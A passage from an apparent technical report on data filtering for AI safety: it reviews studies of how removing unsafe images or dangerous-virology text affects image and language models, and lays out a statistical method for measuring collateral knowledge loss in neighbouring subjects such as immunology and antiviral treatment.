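Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and developers often filter out sexual or violent ones. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *No Safe Dose*, using a dataset of 7.94 million pictures made by other image generators. An automatic classifier flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, in categories such as weapons, nudity and violence. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven versions of the dataset, which contained between 100,000 and about 8 million images, with between 0% and 9.6% flagged as unsafe.

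The researchers then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them written to elicit unsafe images. Removing all the flagged pictures lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. On the harmless prompts, the share was about 1% for every model.

They found no systematic loss of quality, based mainly on three measures applied to pictures generated from 30,000 everyday captions:

- **FID** compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower is better.
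- **CLIPScore** measures how well each picture matches its caption. Higher is better.
- **ImageReward** predicts which pictures people would prefer. Higher is better.

The table compares the original dataset with the filtered one and with a random sample of 100,000 images that had the same share of unsafe images as the original. The last row shows results from the 10,000 mostly adversarial prompts and uses a different measure of distance between sets of pictures. The researchers treat this measure as a sign of how varied the pictures are.

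| Measure | Original, 7.94 million images | Filtered, 7.85 million | Sample of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 27.9 | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| CLIPScore | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.256 |
| ImageReward | −1.191 | −1.226 | −1.209 |
| Distance on test prompts (lower is better) | 36.4 | 33.1 | 71.1 |

The filtered model had the worst FID and ImageReward of the seven models, but the differences were too small to mean much. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds to check the unsafe rates, but they list only one set of quality scores per dataset.

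In the last column, training on 100,000 images instead of nearly 8 million made the pictures much less varied by the measure in the last row, yet FID on everyday captions improved. If FID can miss the loss of almost 99% of the training images, it could easily miss a gap in one subject.

The captions also describe ordinary scenes, so they rarely cover subjects near the filter's target. For nudity and violence, these subjects might include anatomy drawings, classical sculpture, surgery and news photographs of war. Like the MMLU score, all three measures are averages, which can hide a loss in quality on these subjects.

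The measures also don't show whether the filter changed how people are depicted. Suppose a dataset of 8 million images has 10,000 beach photographs, half of women and half of men, and the filter wrongly removes 40% of the women and 10% of the men. Women's share of the beach photographs falls from 50% to 40%, although the removed photographs make up only 0.03% of the dataset. Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filter had a similarly uneven effect on language models. A researcher could look for this effect in images by giving both models the same neutral prompts, such as "a person at the beach", and counting who appears.

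Another of the study's findings suggests that side effects may be modest. The classifier flagged weapons in 2.9% of the filtered model's pictures, compared with 3.7% of the unfiltered model's, and nudity in 2.7%, compared with 4.5%. The researchers think the filtered model makes these pictures by combining what it learned from individually safe ones. If it can still produce much of what the filter was meant to prevent, it can probably still depict most related subjects too.

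A stricter filter might do more harm. Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model only on images that four classifiers all labeled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the filtered dataset. Many of those images were presumably harmless, since only one of the classifiers had flagged most of them. They report no quality scores for that model.

### What carries over to language models

The protein and language results agree that filtering affects the target more as models grow and barely changes an average over distant material. The protein results are less useful for predicting losses close to the target in language models, partly because the closest proteins were not scored separately and partly because text is more interconnected. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models relied on data from a virus family to predict that family well. In Shilov and colleagues' language models,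 by contrast, loss rose even on neighboring subjects that the filter had left in place. Filtering could therefore harm a language model more than a protein model on material near the target.

Sequence identity is a better scale than taxonomy for measuring side effects, because a protein model learns only from sequences. By taxonomy, a bacterial protein is far from any virus, but the widest ESM-2 filter removed 1.9 million proteins from cellular organisms because their sequences resembled viral ones. For text, this is a reason to compare questions with the removed documents rather than rely on subject labels such as "virology" and "immunology".

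Some side effects have no counterpart in these models. A protein model doesn't follow instructions, reason through a medical case or judge whether a request is malicious, so it can't show whether filtering weakens those abilities. It also can't show how far general reasoning makes up for missing facts. For example, a language model may be able to work out a missing fact about vaccines from related facts.

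## How to build a test of neighbouring subjects

No standard benchmark focuses on the subjects that a bioweapons filter is most likely to damage, so a developer who wants to measure collateral loss has to build most of the test. The developer starts with the text the filter removed and finishes by publishing a score for each neighbouring subject. The example in this section is a hypothetical filter for dangerous virology that removed 5 million documents from a corpus of 100 million.

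### Auditing the removed text

The developer first takes a random sample of the removed documents and has biologists sort them into target domain, near domain and unrelated material. With 1,000 documents, the estimated share of harmless text has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Papers, web pages and forum posts need separate samples, because a filter can be accurate on one kind of text and poor on another. O'Brien and colleagues looked through text their filter had removed and judged that most of the posts in it from StackExchange, a question-and-answer network, were probably mistakes.

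Their blocklist results are also a reason not to rely on precision measured on a labelled test set. Precision was 58% on labelled papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% on the broader test set described earlier, with 98% recall on both. The language model that had extracted the blocklist's terms also classified about 75,000 flagged web pages and placed only about 8,500 (11%) in the target domain. If that share held for everything the blocklist removed in the first phase of training, about 30 million of the 34 million removed documents were outside the target domain. This estimate is rough because the researchers don't describe the pages as a random sample, and a model rather than an expert classified them.

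The blocklist's terms give a first idea of which subjects lost text. The published sample, 100 of the 6,178 terms, includes "memory b cells" from immunology, the HIV drug "elvitegravir", and "virological surveillance" from public health. It also includes "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA, and "dulbecco's modified eagle medium", a liquid for growing cells. The blocklist flagged any document with at least two listed terms, so it would flag a cancer study that named both the enzyme and the liquid.

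Even after the classifier had reviewed the flagged documents, the filter removed some that had nothing to do with biology, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting source code. O'Brien and colleagues printed only a few random examples from each source, too few to estimate how common such mistakes were.

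*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) is a good model for a larger audit. It sampled 100,000 documents that a blocklist of offensive words had removed from C4 and grouped them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

Clustering is easy to run, but it mostly sorts documents by topic. Wettig and colleagues found that their clusters matched topics much better than formats, such as academic writing or tutorials. They use small classifiers to label each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Format matters because a filter might leave plenty of news about vaccines while removing most of the research papers, from which a model would learn specialised facts. Their topics are too broad for this test, since all of health is one category, but the same method works with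 a finer list.

### From the audit to a list of subjects

A count of removed documents is hard to interpret without knowing how many remain. *AboutMe* (2024), which examined filters for text quality, reports a removal rate for each topic. One set of rules removed 47% of pages in a cluster about fashion and 19% in a cluster about law. The paper also lists which rules caused the removals. A developer of a safety filter could similarly list the blocklist terms that removed the most harmless text in each subject.

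In the example, the audit finds that 1 million of the 5 million removed documents belonged to the target domain. The developer then trains a classifier to label the harmless documents by subject in both the removed and remaining text.

| Subject | Harmless documents removed | Harmless documents kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | 900,000 | 2,100,000 | 30% |
| Antiviral treatment | 400,000 | 600,000 | 40% |
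| Laboratory methods | 600,000 | 3,400,000 | 15% |
| Vaccine policy | 500,000 | 4,500,000 | 10% |
| Everything else | 1,600,000 | about 84 million | 2% |

Immunology lost the most documents, but antiviral treatment lost the largest share of its documents and has the least text left for the model to learn from. The share lost is therefore the better guide to where the model may have lost knowledge, and the subjects with the highest shares should get the most questions. The test also needs a control subject that is far from the target and contains no medicine, such as economic history. To see how far the damage extends, a developer can add subjects in between and plot the damage against distance from the target.

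### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from sources chosen without the filter, such as licensing exams, clinical guidelines, laboratory manuals and lists of problems from people who work in each subject. If the developer uses the filter's classifier to decide which questions are harmless, the test will leave out harmless material that the classifier mistakes for dangerous, where losses are most likely. Rathi and Radford had a version of this problem when they cleaned their biology test papers with the method they had used to label the filter's training data.

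Writing questions only from removed documents would exaggerate the loss across the subject, because those questions would test the facts the model is most likely to be missing. It is better to choose the questions first, then search the training text for documents that answer each one and record how many the filter removed. The developer can later check whether the model lost mainly the facts whose sources were removed.

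The developer also has to search the training text for the test questions. In the C4 study, the share of test inputs that appeared word for word in the corpus ranged from under 2% to over 50% across tests. If the filter removed a web page containing an exam question, the unfiltered model might have memorised the answer while the filtered model was never trained on it. The filtered model's lower score would then look like a loss of knowledge when only a memorised answer was missing.

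*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes two ways to check whether overlap between training text and test questions affects the results. The researchers compared a method of selecting training text with random selection. They first dropped 161 of 36,934 test questions that overlapped with the training text, which changed their method's advantage by 0.05 points or less. They then removed the overlapping training documents and retrained the 1.3-billion-parameter models, and the advantage fell from 4.1 points to 3.4. Every developer should at least drop the overlapping questions, because doing so takes almost no extra work.

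Two experts should then independently mark each question as benign, target or disputed. The test has to exclude target questions, because the filter is meant to lower scores on them. Disputed questions can go into a separate group. Writing at most one question from each source document also helps, because it makes the answers closer to independent.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues looked for other shortcuts by giving three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the correct option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

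The researchers removed those 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. The next table shows accuracy on each part of the test. The scores on the robust subset differ slightly from those in the study's main results, given earlier.

| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 |
| 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 |
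| 868 in the robust subset | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 |

The filtered model's score fell most on questions that a model can answer from the answer options alone, where one might expect a filter to make little difference. Ruling out implausible options probably takes some biology, and the filtered model knew less of it. These questions therefore test both knowledge of the specific fact and general familiarity with the subject. Removing them makes a fall easier to interpret, but it also removes many easy questions and makes the measured loss smaller. A developer should report scores with and without them.

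If a question in a new test can be answered by a shortcut, rewriting it is better than deleting it, because deletion can leave some topics with few questions. The options should be similar in length, and the correct letter should vary. Writers can overcorrect for length. If the correct answer is never the longest of four, a model that rules out the longest option and guesses among the rest will score 33%.

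A cloze format prevents a model from comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, because otherwise longer answers would score lower just for having more tokens. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

The cloze subset can miss real differences between models. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 8 points higher than the unfiltered model on the full multiple-choice test, but in cloze format both scored about 36%. The developer should use both formats and decide before testing which one will provide the main result.

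A filter could also lower scores by removing text that happened to contain multiple-choice questions, leaving the model less familiar with the format. When O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their models extra practice on such questions, WMDP-Bio scores rose by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 2.0 for the filtered one. The gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause it. A developer can easily repeat this check on a test of immunology.

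### Errors in existing questions

Reusing public questions saves money, but some question sets contain many mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions have errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors. The answer key was wrong for 33 of these, and most of the other 24 were unclear. Other biology subjects had far fewer faulty questions, with five in high school biology, two in college biology and none in medical genetics.

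These errors make a loss of virology knowledge look smaller than it is. Suppose a model that could answer 90% of virology questions correctly is reduced to guessing. On the 43 sound questions, its accuracy falls from 90% to 25%. On the 33 questions with a wrong key, its score rises from about 3% to 25%, because random guesses match the wrong key more often than its earlier, mostly correct answers did. If its score on the other 24 questions doesn't change, its overall virology score falls by about 21 points instead of 65.

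Real models' scores are consistent with this. Gema and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on the sound ones. When they counted only the sound questions, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters rose from 16th place to joint first.

The corrected set, MMLU-Redux, is public, so a developer can keep only the questions marked as sound. That leaves 43 in virology, and a paired test on so few would reliably detect only a fall of about 19 points or more. MMLU-Redux is therefore more useful for college biology and medical genetics, though it has at most 100 checked questions in each.

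### Open-ended and applied tasks

People rarely ask a model multiple-choice questions. A doctor might ask which vaccines are safe for a patient who takes drugs that suppress the immune system. A laboratory technician might ask why a DNA-copying reaction produced nothing, and a health official might ask for a comparison of two vaccination schedules. Each of these tasks requires several facts at once, so a model that has lost one of them can give a wrong answer even if it does well on questions that test facts separately.

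Rathi and Radford's test of health questions is a useful starting point. They graded answers for relevance, coherence and correctness, and used general instructions with similar sentence structure as a control. A test of collateral loss would add a third group of questions from the near domain. It also needs an expert-written list of the points a good answer must include, because a grader that checks only general quality may miss a mistake in a fluent answer. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

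Both models need the same training in following instructions before this test. The developer should run the test before training the models to refuse dangerous requests, or count refusals separately from wrong answers. Repeating each task with a relevant reference document in the prompt shows how much of the lost performance a search tool could restore. The tests of harm recognition described earlier can use the same subjects.

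A model's open-ended answers vary from one sample to the next, which adds noise. In one example, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More samples can't make up for too few questions, though, because some of the variation comes from which questions are on the test.

### How many questions

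The required number of questions depends on the smallest fall worth detecting and on how often the two models' answers differ. As *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains, a paired comparison is more likely to detect a difference if the test is larger, the difference is bigger or the models agree more often. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference they care about. For a significance level of 5%, the approximate formula is

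n = 7.85 × c / δ²

Here c is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong, δ is the fall in accuracy as a fraction, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. With c at 20%, detecting a 5-point fall takes 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 630 questions.

| Fall to detect | 10% of answers change | 20% change | 30% change |
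|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |

A pilot with a few hundred questions gives an estimate of c, which can vary greatly between comparisons. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), one kind of change to the input of video question-answering models altered whether the answer was right on only 2.5 to 7.5% of questions. A 3.0-point gain from that change was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another change that altered more answers. Two separately trained models will probably disagree more often, and the earlier estimate of 20 to 25% is a reasonable guess until the pilot is done.

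Standard calculators can easily give the wrong number of questions. Many assume two separate groups, so users have to adjust the output for the correlation between the models' answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, worked through a comparison that needed 1,028 paired questions. With three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala checked, the obvious adjustment gave only 515. A developer who made this mistake would have much less than an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

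Testing several subjects at once also makes false alarms more likely, as noted earlier for MMLU. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For a 5-point fall with c at 20%, this raises the number of questions needed per subject from 630 to about 890 for four subjects and 1,100 for twelve. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which ran many paired tests with this correction, lists the smallest detectable effect for different sample sizes and significance levels. The results of a test of neighbouring subjects should include the same information, so that readers know how small a loss the test could detect.

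In the example, the developer writes 1,000 questions for each of the four subjects, plus ten for every percentage point of the subject's text that the filter removed. This gives 1,300 questions in immunology, 1,400 in antiviral treatment, 1,150 in laboratory methods and 1,100 in vaccine policy. If two experts each spend three minutes on every question, checking all 4,950 takes them about 500 hours combined.

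### The comparison models

The test mainly compares the filtered model with an unfiltered model trained in the same way. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, helps separate the effect of losing particular documents from the effect of having less text.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows why this control is useful. The researchers tried to predict which fine-tuning examples would make a model misbehave, then removed those examples. Their method removed 244 of 1,000, so they also trained models after deleting 244 at random. For two of the three models, the method reduced misbehaviour more than random deletion did. For GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better, and a second selection of examples gave the same ranking. Without the control, the researchers could have credited their method with an improvement that random deletion would also have produced.

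A pretraining filter may need a stricter control than purely random removal. Suppose the filter removes mostly scientific papers, while random removal takes mostly ordinary web pages. If the filtered model does worse in immunology, it may have lost immunology in particular or simply trained on less science. A better control removes the same number of papers, web pages and forum posts as the filter, chosen at random within each kind. All the models should train on the same number of tokens, and the developer should say what replaced the removed text.

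The random-removal control matters most when a filter removes a large part of the corpus. If the filter removes 1% and the developer has plenty of similar text to replace it, the control model will be almost the same as the unfiltered one, and the money is better spent on repeating the main comparison.

Adding questions to the test does not reduce the effect of chance in training. If the developer can train only one extra model, a good choice is the baseline suggested earlier, a second unfiltered model with a different random seed. If the developer trains several filtered and several unfiltered models, it should publish the result for every model as well as the average.

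### Fixing the tolerated loss in advance

"No significant drop" can mean that the filter did no harm or that the test was too small to detect the harm. To claim that a filter is acceptable, the developer has to set a limit on how large a loss to accept and then show that the actual loss is smaller. Statisticians call this limit an equivalence margin, or a non-inferiority margin when only a loss matters.

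The developer should fix the limit before seeing any results, and preferably publish it. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to choose a limit just above the measured loss. The right limit depends on how the model will be used. A loss of five points means one more wrong answer in every 20 questions, which might be tolerable for a student's study aid but not for advice on treatment. People who work in the subject can judge this better than the team that built the filter.

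The loss is acceptably small if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above the limit, and too large if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the limit is a loss of 5 points and 20% of answers change. If the filter did no harm, a test with 630 questions has an 80% chance of showing that the loss is acceptably small. If the true loss is 2 points, only 3 points separate it from the limit, and the test needs 1,740 questions for the same chance.

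Claiming that every subject is within the limit doesn't require a Bonferroni correction, because every subject has to pass its own test. But a harmless filter may fail by chance. If four subjects each have an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all four will pass only 41% of the time. With about 1,040 questions per subject, each subject's chance rises to 95%, and all four will pass 81% of the time.

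The results of the example might look like this, with a limit of 5 points.

| Subject | Text removed | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change after filtering (95% interval) | Change after random removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | 30% | 1,300 | 169 | 91 | −6.0 (−8.4 to −3.6) | −0.8 | Real loss, may exceed limit |
| Antiviral treatment | 40% | 1,400 | 230 | 104 | −9.0 (−11.5 to −6.5) | −0.5 | Exceeds limit |
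| Laboratory methods | 15% | 1,150 | 102 | 72 | −2.6 (−4.9 to −0.4) | −0.6 | Real loss, within limit |
| Vaccine policy | 10% | 1,100 | 104 | 99 | −0.5 (−3.0 to +2.1) | −0.3 | Within limit |

"Lost" is the number of questions that only the unfiltered model answered correctly, and "gained" is the number that only the filtered model answered correctly. Removing documents at random had little effect, so the losses in immunology and antiviral treatment probably come from the specific documents that the filter removed. The developer would have reason to loosen the filter for text on antiviral drugs, or to add more harmless text about them, and then test again with new questions. The loss in laboratory methods is probably real but small enough to accept under the rule. It would probably not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, so the test should be repeated before anyone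 treats the loss as established.

Alongside the table, the developer should publish the filter's threshold, the text that replaced the removed documents, the number of training runs and the scores on the control subject. An average over the four subjects can be a useful summary, but it shouldn't replace the separate scores.

### Disputed questions and public tests

Experts won't always agree on where the dangerous material begins. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the target as WMDP-Bio, and they acknowledge that a deployed system would need a more careful boundary. People disagree even on simpler judgments. When three of Gema and colleagues' annotators judged whether virology questions were faulty, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

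A developer can calculate the results twice, with and without the disputed questions. If the immunology score falls by 6 points in one version and 7 in the other, the dispute hardly matters. If it falls by 7 points with the disputed questions and only 1 without them, most of the loss is in the disputed material, and the argument is about what the filter should remove. The developer could then reasonably defend the loss as intended, but should say so openly.

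Publishing detailed results might also help an attacker, because a list of the model's weak subjects gives some idea of what the filter removed and what further training would need to restore. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed text as a precaution. The risk is a good reason to withhold the blocklist, the removed documents and questions close to the target, but a weaker reason to withhold a score for immunology or vaccine policy. An attacker learns little from a loss in harmless knowledge, and anyone can test an open-weight model anyway.

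If the questions are public, developers may adjust their filters until their scores look good, and the questions may end up in the training text of later models. An outside evaluator could keep most of the questions private and publish the subject list, a few examples and the scores. The public then couldn't check every question for mistakes, so the evaluator should let some independent experts see the full set.

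### Cheaper substitutes

The most serious objection is the amount of computing that comparison models require. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips, or about 15,600 chip-hours. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for a training run, but also training an unfiltered model for comparison doubles the total, and adding a model trained on data with random parts removed triples it. A full-size comparison for a leading commercial model is not feasible for most developers.

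| Substitute | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Audit of the removed text, with no new models | Any measurement of what the model lost |
| Existing benchmarks scored by subject | Most specialised knowledge, and subjects such as immunology |
| Prediction loss on neighbouring text | Whether the model's answers got worse |
| Much smaller matched pair | Facts that only larger models learn |
| Matched pair that differs only in the final training phase | Damage from filtering earlier in training |
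| Public filtered and unfiltered models | Information about the developer's own filter |

The audit is the best first step because it needs no training runs and can make the other steps unnecessary. If a filter removed 1% of the harmless text in every neighbouring subject, the model is unlikely to have lost much knowledge of those subjects, though it may still lack a few specialised facts. If the filter removed 40% of the text on antiviral treatment, the developer knows to test the model on that subject.

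The usual next step is to train a small matched pair of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and compare them using prediction loss and cloze questions instead of standard multiple-choice tests, for the reasons given earlier. If the developer can train pairs at three sizes, the trend is more informative than any single result, because a gap that grows with size suggests that filtering may do more harm to the full model.

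Filtering only the final phase saves more computing time. In O'Brien and colleagues' setup, that phase used 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, so training two models from the same checkpoint would take about 1,400 hours of computing per model instead of 15,600. The comparison would be more useful than its short training time suggests, because this phase had a larger share of scientific text than the first. It would still tend to understate the loss, because both models would already have been trained on the unfiltered web text.

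The public models from the same study are most useful for trying out the test. A developer can run draft questions on the filtered and unfiltered versions, find the questions that both models always get right or always get wrong, and estimate how often the two models' answers differ. This gives a value for c before the developer trains anything, and it shows whether the questions can detect the effects of at least one real filter.
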